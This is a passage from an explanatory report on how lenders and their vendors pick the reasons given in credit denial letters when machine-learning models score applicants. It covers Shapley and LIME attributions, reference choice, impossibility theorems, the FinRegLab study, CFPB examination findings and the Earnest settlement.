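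Grouping also keeps the vendor from scoring impossible applicants. Utilization is the balance divided by the credit limit, so nobody could have the reference's utilization with the applicant's balance and limit. Sudjianto and Burakov therefore replace all three together. But the notice has to be specific, and the vendor can't tell from a large share for this group whether the reason is a high utilization, a high balance or a low limit. The vendor also can't get a group's share by adding up shares it has already computed for single inputs, because the group's share generally differs from their sum. For the second applicant, the three late-payment inputs had separate shares totaling 4.55, while the group's share was 4.48.

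Sudjianto and Burakov also separate the reason for a score from evidence about default. Suppose applicants with otherwise similar records have a 10 percent risk of default, and one applicant's revolving credit raises her estimated risk to 20 percent. The increase measures what her revolving credit adds to the prediction, and it is strong evidence about her. But it doesn't measure what separates her score from an approved applicant's, and they say it shouldn't serve as an adverse action reason.

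Nair and colleagues wanted restrictions on the model as well. If experts expect risk to rise with late payments, the model's predicted risk should never fall as late payments increase, or the explanations will make no sense. They also argued that the model should be continuous, meaning that a tiny change in an input shouldn't make the score jump. Decision trees aren't continuous, and neither is Ruth's scorecard, where an applicant loses 25 points when her utilization passes 70 percent. It seems odd to call scorecards unsuitable for explanation when they are the easiest models to explain. The objection is fairer as a criticism of the 70 percent cutoff, since a lender would find it hard to justify treating 70 and 71 percent so differently.

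### When two factors count only together

Averaging over orders can leave an important factor off the notice. Shanklin and colleagues imagine an applicant who differs from the reference on four factors. A short credit history and high utilization together add 4 to her log-odds of default, but neither adds anything alone. Delinquency adds 3 and inquiries add 2.5 regardless of the other factors, so the total gap is 9.5.

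In 12 of the 24 orders, the short history comes after the high utilization and adds 4. In the other 12, it comes before and adds nothing, so its average contribution is 2. By the same reasoning, the high utilization also averages 2.

| Factor | Baseline Shapley share | Fall in score if only this factor is corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Short history | 2 | 4 |
| High utilization | 2 | 4 |
| Delinquency | 3 | 3 |
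| Inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons names delinquency and inquiries, but correcting either the history or the utilization would lower the applicant's score more than correcting either factor on the notice. If the credit bureau had misreported her utilization, the notice would give her no reason to check it.

The lender could instead rank the factors by the right-hand column and name history and utilization. But these two factors produce a single effect together, so correcting both lowers the score by only 4, the same as correcting either one. Correcting delinquency and inquiries lowers it by 5.5. The best pair to correct is delinquency and one of the two interacting factors, which lowers the score by 7, but neither ranking produces that pair.

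Shanklin and colleagues give a counterexample where the right-hand column does worse. Suppose a penalty applies if either of two factors is bad, and an applicant is bad on both. Correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so each factor's individual effect is zero and the notice omits the penalty. They conclude that the first example gives a reason to doubt the Shapley ranking but no rule to replace it.

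Suppose this penalty is also 4. Baseline Shapley gives each of the two factors a share of 2, as it did for history and utilization. The shares are identical for both applicants, even though one needs to correct only a single factor to remove the penalty and the other has to correct both.

A longer notice would help in the first example, where four reasons would cover every factor, but it would help less with a model that has 20. The lender could also treat history and utilization as one factor, which would then have the largest share, and describe the combination in its own words. Regulation B allows new reasons, but someone has to notice the interaction first, and a bank can't do that if it sees only the vendor's codes.

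The ranking also depends on which output the vendor explains. Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, found that the most important feature can differ depending on whether the Shapley values divide the probability, the log-odds or the yes-or-no decision. Suppose, with the same four factors, that the lender refuses anyone who scores more than 6 above the reference. To explain the decision, the vendor adds the factors in each of the 24 possible orders and counts how often each one changes the result from approval to refusal. History does so in 10 orders, utilization in another 10, and delinquency and inquiries in 2 each. The notice would now list history and utilization, which the first method left out.

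It is unclear whether the law requires reasons for the lender's decision or for the model's score. ECOA requires the reasons for the action taken, which suggests the decision, but the methods in the CFPB's comments compare applicants' points, which suggests the score.

### Why "faithful" leaves choices open

Shanklin and colleagues argue that such disagreements arise because the requirement of faithfulness is not fully specified. A list of factors can't be accurate or inaccurate until its meaning is specified. "Delinquency, inquiries" could mean that the refusal depended on these factors, that they would have been enough to cause it, or that they had the largest shares of the gap.

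They describe every test of faithfulness by three choices: which altered versions of the application to run through the model (the comparisons), what response from the model counts in the explanation's favor (the assessment), and how to combine the results into a single grade (the aggregation). They rewrote eight published tests in these terms and showed that each rewritten version ranks explanations exactly as the original does.

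They also built a small model on which three of the tests disagree. It has four features and gives the explained input a score of 20. Removing each feature on its own lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1 respectively. Three rival explanations each give every feature a number and name the two features with the highest numbers. One test measures how badly the numbers predict the effect of removing single features. Another keeps only the named features and measures how much of the score is left. The third removes the named features and measures how far the score falls.

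| Features named | Prediction error (lower is better) | Score left with only these features (higher is better) | Fall when these are removed (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 1 | 14 |
| 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 7 | 15 |
| 3 and 4 | 28 | 6 | 19 |

Each explanation does best on one test. Removing feature 3 or feature 4 alone barely changes the score, but removing both eliminates almost all of it. More data or computing would not determine which explanation is best, because each test correctly measures something different.

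Shanklin and colleagues considered two other accounts of the disagreement and rejected both. One is that the tests might be imperfect measurements of a single quantity, which they rejected because each test defines a different quantity. The other is that people might hold rival ideas of what faithfulness is, as they do with fairness. They rejected this because all eight tests check an explanation against the model's outputs, but that reason depends on which tests they chose. The paper leaves out tests that intervene on the model itself, and someone who thinks a faithful explanation must match the model's internal computation does hold a rival idea.

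A lender still can't call just any list faithful. Once the three choices are fixed, an explanation is either faithful or not, and a factor that the model ignores can't count as something the refusal depended on. The justification for the choices has to come from the setting in which people use the explanation.

Shanklin and colleagues think a reference close to the cutoff suits credit notices, because a notice explains why the lender refused an applicant instead of approving her and should help her see where she fell short. They also cite the comments' method of comparing her with applicants who barely passed. This argument is weaker, because the comments equally accept a comparison with all applicants.

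They find that the setting doesn't determine how to treat joint effects. Dividing a joint effect, as the Shapley ranking does, avoids counting it twice. But helping applicants find errors and improve favors ranking factors by how much difference correcting them would make. Regulation B requires the principal reasons but doesn't define them as the largest shares of anything. They leave justifying the other two choices, assessment and aggregation, to future work.

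So asking the vendor whether its codes are "faithful" isn't enough for Ruth's bank. The vendor could truthfully say yes and still use a reference, an output or a treatment of joint effects that the bank would have rejected.

### LIME and counterfactual explanations

Other methods, such as LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations), estimate each factor's importance without dividing a gap. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of an application, records the model's score for each, and fits a linear formula to these scores. It treats the formula's coefficients as the importance of each factor. Nair and colleagues rejected such methods for use in notices because the refused applicant and the approved reference may be far apart, and a linear formula that fits well near one may fit badly between them.

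A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have produced a different result. For Ruth's original scorecard, one would be "If your balances had been under 30 percent of your limits, we would have approved you." *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) proposed that the ideal counterfactual changes the applicant's values as little as possible, but added that several different counterfactuals are often more informative than the closest one.

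*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) groups counterfactuals with the principal reasons of American credit law, because both highlight a few features and withhold the rest. But principal reasons are meant to show an applicant what the lender held against her, while counterfactuals are meant to show her what to do next. A counterfactual can therefore mislead her about why she was denied. If the decision depended mostly on something she can't change, advice about what she can change may hide that, which is a serious fault under a law against discrimination.

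Much of their criticism applies to both kinds of explanation. Both treat changing a feature as something an applicant can simply do. An applicant who changes jobs for a higher income also resets their length of employment, and the lender may refuse them again. If they wait for a raise instead, their income and length of employment both increase, and they may need a smaller raise than the explanation suggested.

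Both kinds also need a common scale for unlike things. A year in a job might equal $5,000 of income on one lender's data and $10,000 on another's, so the two lenders could give the same person different reasons. Neither figure reflects how hard either change would be for that person. Advice to stay in a job may also be bad for someone who needs another employer's health insurance.

Explanations can also fail because of the model. Lenders retrain their models, so an applicant may make the suggested changes and then be assessed by a different model when she reapplies. If a model favors two to four years in a job over five or more, "length of employment" doesn't tell her whether her time in the job was too short or too long. The outcome is also rarely just yes or no, so a counterfactual might show her how to qualify for an expensive loan when she would accept only a cheap one.

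Barocas and colleagues are most worried about the discretion this leaves to lenders, who could choose explanations that serve their own interests. They wanted the law to require lenders to disclose how they generate explanations, and suggested exploring a duty to act in applicants' best interests. When a vendor generates the codes, much of this discretion passes to the vendor, and a lender can't disclose a method it doesn't know. Giving applicants many counterfactuals, or a tool to try out changes, would make them less dependent on someone else's choice of explanation. But enough answers could let an outsider reconstruct the model, which a vendor has good reason to prevent.

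*Feature Responsiveness Scores* (2024) gives some idea of how poorly the usual methods work as advice. On credit data, 48.1 percent of SHAP explanations highlighted monthly income, but the applicant could have won approval by changing her income alone in only about a fifth of those cases. For credit utilization, which 32.3 percent of the explanations highlighted, the share was 10.7 percent. The explanations can still be accurate accounts of the refusals, since a factor can contribute heavily to a refusal even when changing it alone wouldn't reverse the result.

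### What the impossibility theorem proves

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this gap between explanation and advice is partly mathematical. Their theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if the shares add up to the difference between the model's output for this person and its average output for the baseline, their term for the reference or group of references. It is linear if, when the model adds up separate effects, each feature gets the share it would get on its own. SHAP and baseline Shapley have both properties.

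Suppose someone sees only the attribution and wants to know how the model would respond to a change in one feature near the applicant's current value, such as whether a small increase would raise or lower the score. By the theorem, no way of reading the attribution is guaranteed to beat random guessing. More exactly, the worst-case rate at which she correctly detects one behavior plus the worst-case rate at which she correctly detects the other cannot exceed 1, which is the sum a coin toss achieves.

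An example with one feature shows why. Suppose an applicant's utilization is 80 percent, the reference's is 20 percent, and the applicant's risk score is 2 points higher. In one model, risk rises steadily between 20 and 80 percent. In another, it rises to 2.5 points above the reference's score at 60 percent, then falls to 2 points above it at 80 percent. Because utilization is the only feature, completeness requires its share to be 2 in both models. Yet lowering her utilization to 70 percent would lower her risk score in the first model and raise it in the second. The proof generalizes this by showing that, for any behavior near the applicant and any attribution value, there is a model that has both.

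The theorem assumes that the feature can vary around the applicant's value and that the baseline includes values outside the range the question is about. It also assumes that the class of possible models includes functions that behave one way near the applicant and continue in straight-line pieces elsewhere. Moderately sized neural networks meet this last condition. Linear models don't, and attribution works for them. Models built from decision trees produce steps instead of sloping lines, so the theorem as stated doesn't cover them, but one could draw the utilization example just as well with steps.

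"No better than guessing" describes the worst case, and the methods might do better on real models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also tested small neural networks on real data, including a set of credit approvals. SHAP came close to random guessing in almost all of their experiments. Simpler local methods, including LIME, sometimes did much better on tabular data, though not reliably.

The theorem's relevance to adverse action notices depends on what the lender claims in them. If the lender claims only that certain factors account for most of the gap between the applicant and a stated reference, the theorem doesn't undermine that claim. Completeness makes the factors' shares add up to the gap, and the comments don't require a lender to say how a factor counted or what would happen if it changed. A notice based on baseline Shapley can meet this standard with any model, however complex.

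The theorem does undermine the use of notices as advice, which was one of Congress's reasons for requiring them. An applicant who reads "credit utilization" will probably try to lower it a little, and the attribution behind the notice can't guarantee that this would help. The restriction Nair and colleagues proposed removes part of the problem. If the lender requires risk never to fall as utilization rises, lowering utilization can't hurt, but it may not help either. On Ruth's old scorecard, cutting her utilization from 82 to 75 percent would earn her no points, because she would still be above 70.

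The theorem also limits what notices can reveal about discrimination. A factor can have a share of zero even if the model uses it, as the past-due accounts in the Wells Fargo example illustrate. So an examiner who never sees a suspicious factor among a lender's reason codes can't conclude that the model doesn't use it.

Bilodeau and colleagues get around the theorem by deciding exactly what one wants to know and then testing the model directly on many altered versions of the application. This works, but it takes many queries, and a lender may not have the access to run them.

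A later paper, *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when inputs are strongly correlated and so carry nearly the same information. Equally good models can rely on different members of a correlated pair. If a vendor retrains its model, an applicant with an unchanged record might therefore get "inquiries in the last 12 months" one quarter and "card inquiries in the last 24 months" the next. Both notices could be accurate, since each describes the model that made that decision. Grouping the two inputs under a single reason, such as "recent inquiries", would avoid this confusion.

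## Experiments that test whether explanations match the model

Two correct methods can give different reasons for the same refusal. To measure how often this happens, and how many tools give wrong reasons, researchers need a model they can run themselves. They can then change an application, score it again and compare the result with the reasons a tool gave. Ruth's bank can't do this with its vendor's model, so experiments on other models are some of the best evidence it has about its own reason codes.

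### The FinRegLab and Stanford study

FinRegLab, a nonprofit research organization, worked with researchers at Stanford's business school to test explanation tools on credit models. FinRegLab (2022) announced the first results in April 2022. Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2023) published an updated version in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* and said they knew of no other independent public evaluation of such tools in consumer lending. Seven technology companies took part, including Fiddler, H2O.ai and Zest AI. Five of them supplied reasons for refusals, and the researchers added four open-source versions of SHAP and LIME. The funders included JPMorgan Chase, a large lender.

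A credit bureau provided records from 2009 to 2017 on a representative sample of American consumers, with 652 features per person. The researchers trained two simpler models on 44 of these features: a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features much as a scorecard does, and a small neural network. They trained two complex models on all 652: a larger neural network and a gradient-boosted model, which adds up the results of many small decision trees. The complex models predicted better. Given one person who defaulted and one who didn't, they ranked the defaulter as riskier 86 or 87 percent of the time, compared with 80 or 82 percent for the simpler models.

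The researchers then took 3,000 applicants for whom the gradient-boosted model predicted a default risk above 10 percent. They treated them as denied and looked for the four features that best explained each denial.

Nobody knows the true reasons for a neural network's refusal, so the researchers used two indirect tests. In the neighbor test, they looked for another applicant with nearly the same values on the four features an explanation cited and checked whether the model refused that person too. Suppose a tool listed Ruth's balances, late payment, job and inquiries as the reasons for her refusal, but the model approved someone who matched her on all four; something else must have counted against Ruth. In the perturbation test, they changed the cited features, in the applicant's favor where possible, and measured how far the applicant's predicted risk fell. For comparison, they ran both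 tests on four features picked at random.

| Method | Complex models: neighbors approved | Complex models: change in predicted risk | Logistic regression: neighbors approved | Logistic regression: change in predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, largest positive values (4 versions) | 4% | −4 points | 9% | −7 points |
| LIME (3 versions) | 28% | +1 point | 18% | −12 points |
| Random features | 33% | 0 | 27% | +1 point |

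On the complex models, SHAP did well when it ranked features by how much they raised the applicant's risk. LIME was barely better than chance on the neighbor test, and changing the features it identified raised the predicted risk slightly on average.

Two other SHAP versions, one of them a company's, ranked features by the size of their effect, regardless of direction. A feature that had helped the applicant could therefore appear among the reasons for refusing her. With one of these versions, the complex models approved 24 percent of the neighbors, compared with at most 6 percent for any version that accounted for direction. If a vendor tells Ruth's bank only that it uses SHAP, the bank doesn't know whether the vendor's version accounts for direction, and the codes can be wrong if it doesn't.

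The best SHAP versions did at least as well on the neighbor test with the complex models as with the logistic regression. But the gap between good and bad tools was wider on complex models, so the choice of tool matters more for a lender that moves to one. The comparison between models is a little unfair to the logistic regression because the researchers picked the 3,000 applicants by their gradient-boosted scores. The logistic regression would have approved some of them, and for those applicants an approved neighbor is no sign of a bad explanation.

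For the logistic regression, SHAP did better on the neighbor test and LIME did better on the perturbation test. Blattner and colleagues suggest that LIME improved because it fits a linear formula near the applicant, which suits this kind of model. A lender that ran only the perturbation test on its logistic regression would have had good reason to choose LIME.

Each test also has a weakness. Suppose a tool names the number of cards on which an applicant is near her limit, but the model uses her total balance instead. Someone with the same number of cards near the limit will usually have a similar total balance, so the model will probably refuse both people, and the wrong reason will pass the neighbor test. The perturbation test catches this mistake, because changing a feature that the model ignores doesn't affect the score. But it changes features while holding everything correlated with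 them fixed, and in a model with hundreds of inputs, changing four rarely moves the score far. Even with the best tool, changing the four features it named brought only 15 percent of the refused applicants under the complex models' cutoff.

The researchers also perturbed the features most closely correlated with the named ones, to test whether the tools could distinguish a feature from its near-duplicates. On the complex models, perturbing the features named by the best SHAP versions always lowered the risk more than perturbing the correlated features did. For LIME, this was true only 56 percent of the time.

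Four companies supplied their own models. When they explained these models, changing the named features lowered predicted risk by 6 to 10 points, more than it did on the researchers' complex models. But the named features outperformed closely related features less consistently, at rates from 62 to 100 percent. A company that builds a model doesn't necessarily explain it most precisely, so banks have reason to be cautious about trusting a vendor's codes just because the vendor built the model.

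The study did not test whether the right feature led to the right phrase in the letter an applicant receives. The bureau required the researchers to hide the names of some features from the companies, and few of the companies turn features into reason codes for their clients anyway. Ruth's bank also can't look up its own vendor, because the report doesn't say which company produced which results. The models came from off-the-shelf algorithms and hadn't gone through the revisions that a lender's production model would.

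### How often the tools agree

Two months before the first FinRegLab results, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) drew attention to disagreement between explanation tools in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. They interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies, and 21 said they had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. One recalled a loan denial where a bankruptcy counted toward the denial in one explanation and against it in another. The researchers then compared six explanation methods on four datasets and found frequent disagreement across different kinds of models.

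They also showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86 percent of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favorite method, or didn't know what to do. The samples are small, and the participants were not choosing reasons for denial letters. Still, a vendor's staff could easily settle such a conflict the same way, and the lender would see only the reason code they chose.

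Disagreement between tools doesn't show which explanation is wrong, but Blattner and colleagues could learn more from it because they knew which tools had passed their tests. The table shows the average number of the four named features that two tools had in common.

| Pair of tools | Logistic regression | Complex models |
|---|---|---|
| Two of the best SHAP versions | 2.38 | 1.79 |
| The same, with features grouped into 14 kinds | 2.71 | 2.25 |
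| Two LIME versions | 1.14 | 0.31 |
| The same, with features grouped into 14 kinds | 2.64 | 1.51 |

The tools that did well on the tests agreed with each other more. They all ranked features by SHAP values, so they were likely to agree, which makes their agreement weaker support for them. Four versions of one method shared fewer than two features out of four when explaining the same refusals by the same complex models, which seems more surprising.

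Some of this disagreement is about detail. A simple model might have one input for late mortgage payments, while a complex model has separate inputs for payments 30, 60 and 90 days late. Two tools can then name different inputs that mean nearly the same thing. Blattner and colleagues write that most of the disagreement among the good tools disappears once they allow for families of features and correlations. Their counts support this only for the coarsest grouping, which sorts features into four types of loan and raises the overlap to 3.10. A letter that gave "mortgage" and "credit card" as its reasons would not be very specific. The 14 kinds, which include credit utilization, age of account and several degrees of delinquency, are closer to the phrases lenders use. With these, two good tools still disagreed on almost half the list.

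Changing the model changed the reasons even more. When the same SHAP version explained the same applicant's refusal by two different models, at most 30 percent of the named features matched. This isn't necessarily a fault, but if Ruth's bank switched vendors and refused her again, she could get mostly new reasons even if her record hadn't changed.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model itself so that explanation methods agree about it more often. The paper came partly from Arthur, one of the seven companies in the FinRegLab study. This training could spare a lender some choices between conflicting explanations. But two methods can agree and both be wrong, so a lender would still have to check the reasons against the retrained model.

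### Changing the comparison applicants

Another experiment isolates the choice of reference, on which Ruth's two lists depended. Sudjianto and Burakov simulated credit bureau records and wrote the formula for default themselves, so they knew every applicant's true risk. The records had six groups of inputs, including delinquency, revolving credit and the age of the credit file. They trained a gradient-boosted model on 100,000 records and set the cutoff to refuse the riskiest 20 percent of applicants. They repeated the experiment five times and explained 400 refusals each time.

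The researchers used the baseline Shapley attribution that Nair and colleagues had proposed, averaged over 50 references for each refused applicant. All the references were applicants who had narrowly passed. Under one policy, the researchers picked 50 at random. Under the other, they picked the 50 most similar to the refused applicant, measuring similarity by how often the model's trees sorted two people into the same final group.

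Switching from random to similar references changed the leading reason for 32 percent of refused applicants, although the applicants, the model and the attribution method stayed the same. The leading reason moved from delinquency to revolving credit for 11 percent and from revolving credit to delinquency for 5 percent, with other changes making up the rest.

Errors in the model mattered little by comparison. When the researchers kept the references fixed and replaced the trained model with the true formula, the leading reason changed for about 7 percent of applicants. Training the model with either of two other software packages changed it for 3 to 6 percent. A bank could therefore validate its vendor's model thoroughly and still overlook the choice of references, which affects its letters most.

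Summary statistics could also hide the effect of changing the references. Delinquency was the leading reason for 57 percent of applicants with random references and 51 percent with similar ones, while revolving credit rose from 26 to 33 percent. An examiner comparing only these totals would see a modest shift and could not tell that the leading reason had changed for a third of the applicants.

Sudjianto and Burakov describe one refused applicant. She has a recent, serious delinquency and uses 53 percent of a credit limit of about $31,000. Her oldest account is more than 24 years old. The table lists each group's contribution in log-odds of default, and a positive number means the group counted against her.

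| | Random passing applicants | Similar passing applicants |
|---|---|---|
| References with an account at least 30 days late | 54% | 100% |
| References' average utilization | 53% | 27% |
| Contribution of delinquency | 1.87 | 0.61 |
| Contribution of revolving credit | −0.07 | 1.14 |
| Contribution of file age | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Total gap, all six groups | 1.76 | 1.75 |

The random references use as much of their credit as she does, so her utilization can't explain why they passed and she didn't. The similar references all have late accounts too, so her delinquency sets her apart less and her utilization sets her apart more. Both sets of contributions account for nearly the same gap.

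A letter with two reasons would name delinquency and the age of her credit file in the first case, and revolving credit and delinquency in the second. The file-age reason would confuse someone who has had credit for 24 years. It appears because the researchers built in an unusual interaction in which younger files carry less risk at high utilization. The reason is accurate for this model, but if the lender names only the factor, as the CFPB's comments allow, she will probably conclude that her history is too short.

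The researchers picked this case because the change was unusually large. The simulation also has only six groups of inputs, and they designed its formula to contain interactions. The share of a lender's own letters that would change may differ from a third.

There is a reasonable case for each policy. Similar references show the applicant what separates her from people with comparable problems who got credit. But they can put her most serious problem lower on the list of reasons, because the references share it. In this example, her delinquency was stronger evidence of default under the true formula than her revolving credit was. Sudjianto and Burakov don't treat such evidence as an adverse action reason, and they let the lender choose the references.

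The CFPB's comments may limit that choice, because an alternative to their two methods must give substantially similar results. A lender that kept only the most similar of the applicants who barely passed might struggle to meet that condition if its leading reason changed for a third of the people it refused. The lender could reply that the two methods can also disagree with each other, as they did for Ruth.

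Small lenders may also have too few applicants for good comparisons. Sudjianto and Burakov also worked with about 9,400 real home-equity credit records, in which only 45 to 76 applicants fell within the band they defined as narrowly passing. They compared each refused applicant with 30 of these. A lender with so few to choose from can't be very selective about who counts as similar, and it may have to widen the band or use applicants from the vendor's other customers.

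The paper lists two further manuscripts by Sudjianto on references, both from September 2026, one on gradient-boosted models and the other on neural networks that use monthly credit histories. *Improving Decision Sparsity* (2024) suggests a compromise that a bank might find easier to review. It uses a fixed set of references, one at the center of each cluster of people with the opposite outcome, so an expert can inspect the whole set before the system explains any decision. Ruth's bank could look through a dozen profiles of approved applicants, but it could hardly review 50 new comparisons for every letter.

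### When the tests disagree

The FinRegLab tests ranked SHAP and LIME in opposite orders on the logistic regression, and researchers in other fields have had the same problem. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) tried to evaluate the measures. It defined a measure's "diagnosticity" as the probability that, given two explanations, the measure ranks the more faithful one higher. To calculate this, researchers need pairs whose correct order they already know. Shanklin and colleagues describe the study's solution as comparing faithful explanations with random ones. This helps weed out bad measures, but a vendor choosing between two plausible lists of reasons needs a measure that makes much finer distinctions.

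Shanklin and colleagues also describe an experiment by Tomsett and co-authors, who applied reliability tests from psychology to measures for saliency explanations, which highlight the parts of an input that mattered most. The measures did not capture the same notion of accuracy. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024) traces much of the disagreement to the formulas, because measures that work in similar ways tend to rank explanations similarly. Someone who picks several measures of one kind can therefore get the same answer repeatedly and mistake it for independent confirmation. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) reports a similar problem with language models, where two faithfulness measures disagreed on about half the cases in one set of questions.

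Much of this evidence comes from images and text, but credit records are tables of numbers. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) observes that researchers have run comparatively few tests on tabular data with known right answers. This makes the credit simulation more valuable, even though its records are artificial, because Sudjianto and Burakov could compare the model's reasons with those from the true formula.

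A bank that buys credit scores from a vendor lacks what it needs for either of the usual checks on an explanation. One is to compare the explanation with the true importance of each feature, which, as Krishna and colleagues point out, is rarely known outside the laboratory. The other is to retrain the model without the features listed as important in the explanation and measure how much worse it performs, which requires access to the model.

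### Explanations from someone with an interest in the answer

Krishna and colleagues cite work by Slack and co-authors showing that LIME and SHAP are vulnerable to manipulation. A model's owner can make the explanations hide the model's reliance on something it shouldn't use, which researchers call fairwashing. These research demonstrations don't show that any credit vendor does this, but they make a good test result less reassuring. SHAP passed the FinRegLab tests on models whose builders weren't trying to hide anything, and it might not do as well on a model whose builder was.

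Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, make a broader argument that doesn't depend on outright deception. They distinguish cooperative settings, where everyone wants the most informative explanation, as when a developer fixes her own model, from adversarial ones, where the provider and recipient want different things. A loan denial is adversarial because the applicant may use the explanation to contest the decision. The bank then has an incentive to give reasons that are hard to challenge, whether or not they are the most revealing.

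The bank can act on that incentive because it can choose among many defensible explanation methods and settings. An outsider who sees only the resulting explanation can't tell whether the bank chose the method and settings on their merits or because the result suited it. Bordt and colleagues conclude that post-hoc explanations are unsuitable for their legal purposes in such situations.

The experiments on credit models support the premise about choice. A provider could have changed the leading reason for a third of the simulated applicants just by changing the references, and both versions would have added up. The experiments don't show that providers make such choices in bad faith. The companies in the FinRegLab study that ignored the direction of an effect had nothing obvious to gain from it, so carelessness seems more likely.

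Bordt and colleagues treat the company that develops a model and the company that uses it as one party, since the developer builds the system for the user and their interests typically align. The interests of Ruth's bank and its vendor partly align. Neither wants a complaint about a denial letter, and the vendor wants to keep the bank as a customer. But the bank signs the letter, so if the codes are wrong, it has given false reasons under its own name. It may also have turned away a good borrower because of a data error it missed. The vendor has secrets to protect and little to gain from a test that might embarrass it.

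Competition gives vendors some reason to care about accuracy, since a company that sells it would suffer if a customer found its codes to be wrong. Zest AI's *Model explainability reexplained* (2025), a white paper for lenders, warns that inferior methods can produce inaccurate notices and says that the company's own experiment validated the accuracy of its technology. But a vendor that designs its own experiment can, when reasonable tests disagree, pick one that its product passes. Ruth's bank should give more weight to a test that the bank or an independent party specified.

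Ruth may be worse off when the bank and the vendor agree. Suppose the model penalizes purchases at pawn shops. The vendor would rather not reveal this and the bank would rather not defend it, so the stated reason "purchasing history" suits them both. Neither has much incentive to be more specific unless a regulator or a court is likely to object. The opposed-interests argument is therefore strongest when it sets Ruth's interests against those of both companies. Between the companies, the bigger danger is probably that the vendor doesn't check its codes carefully and the bank can't tell.

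The conclusion that post-hoc explanations are unsuitable still seems too strong for denial letters, because fixing the method limits what the vendor can say. If the vendor must use baseline Shapley values with a given reference and a given grouping of inputs, those choices determine each factor's score, and the vendor can't name a factor that the model ignores. If it had to commit to these choices before any applications arrived, it couldn't tailor the reasons to each applicant. It might still commit to choices that suited it overall, so somebody else would need to review them.

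Bordt and colleagues also doubt that testing explanations is worthwhile. They argue that an examiner can at best confirm that an explanation is consistent with the decision, and that an examiner with enough access to do more would learn more by testing the decisions directly. That is good advice for someone investigating discrimination, but it doesn't help Ruth, who has a right to reasons but no access to the model. It also doesn't help her bank, which has to give accurate reasons even if every decision was sound.

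They accept that any use of an opaque model leaves its owner considerable discretion. For anyone unwilling to grant that discretion, they see no solution but to forbid such models and require ones that people can interpret directly. In lending, this would reduce the discretion but not end it. Ruth's original scorecard was about as easy to interpret as a model can be, and her bank could still have told her to focus on either her job or her late payment.

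## What surveys, examinations and enforcement show about lenders' practice

There is less evidence about working lenders than about the models in those experiments, which researchers could run as often as they liked. Most of it comes from officials who can demand a lender's records, or from firms describing their own practices. It shows a good deal about how lenders choose and check their reasons, but neither the examinations nor the surveys measured how many denial letters gave wrong reasons.

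### What federal examiners found at auto lenders

The CFPB examines lenders in private and publishes some of its findings without naming the lenders. Its *Supervisory Highlights* (2025), a special edition on advanced technologies, covers auto lenders that used models built with AI or machine learning. Some of the models had more than a thousand input variables.

Examiners found that the lenders had not done enough to ensure that their adverse action notices complied with the law, including in how they selected reasons when a model's score led to the denial. The lenders also had not validated that their selection process produced accurate results, and examiners told them to test and validate it. The lenders revised their policies and submitted reports on their validation work, which the examiners were still reviewing when the CFPB published these findings.

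The lenders were at fault because they didn't know whether their reasons were true, and Ruth's bank has the same problem. The CFPB did not report that any reason was false, and the lenders' codes may have been excellent. But the FinRegLab study found that explanation tools vary widely in quality, and a lender that hasn't tested its tool can't tell whether it is a good one.

The finding may also concern only one lender, because the CFPB protects lenders' identities by writing "institutions" in the plural even when a finding involves just one. The CFPB doesn't say who built the models, which explanation methods the lenders used or what test would have satisfied the examiners.

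The examiners found that the auto lenders had no process for adequately reviewing variables for fair lending risks before using them in a model. The lenders kept any variable that appeared to add to the model's accuracy, without assessing how much it added or documenting a business reason for it. A lender that can't say why a variable is in its model will have trouble describing that variable to an applicant in a notice, and may be reluctant to try.

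At credit card lenders, CFPB examiners found worse outcomes for Black and Hispanic applicants than for white applicants. They used open-source software to look for alternatives to the lenders' models, and for most of the models they found one that appeared to reduce the disparities meaningfully while predicting about as well. Examiners with enough access to do this could presumably test reason codes too, but the CFPB doesn't describe such a test and left that work to the auto lenders.

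The search for less discriminatory models relied on the effects test, which the CFPB has since removed from Regulation B. The finding about notices relied on the duty to give accurate reasons, which still applies, but the examiners also relied on Circular 2022-03, which the CFPB withdrew four months later.

### The Earnest settlement

A state case shows in more detail how a wrong reason can get into a denial letter. On July 10, 2025, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest Operations, which makes and refinances private student loans (*AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). Earnest denied the allegations and did not admit breaking any law.

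The *Assurance of Discontinuance* from the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office sets out the terms and the allegations. Earnest's own models screened applications in stages. Some applicants failed automatic "knockout rules", and others received a score that recommended approval or denial and an interest rate. Until 2018, underwriters could in practice override the recommendation.

The office alleged that Earnest's notices had several problems. Employees who declined an application by hand chose one to three reasons from a drop-down menu. Some versions of the menu lacked educational factors that the models scored, such as the type of degree, the school's rank and its "cohort default rate", the average rate of loan defaults associated with the school. When the real reason was missing, the employee picked another one.

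Earnest also used a model to generate the reasons automatically. Sometimes this model failed to produce a specific reason, and an employee then had to work out why the scoring model had declined the application without any insight into how it had reached its result.

Earnest's refinancing model began as a scorecard with factors and weights that people had chosen, so the gaps in the menu had little to do with opaque mathematics. Anyone with the points table could have identified the factors that lowered a score, but an employee couldn't put them in the letter if the menu had no phrase for them. The FinRegLab study didn't cover the step of putting identified factors into the letter.

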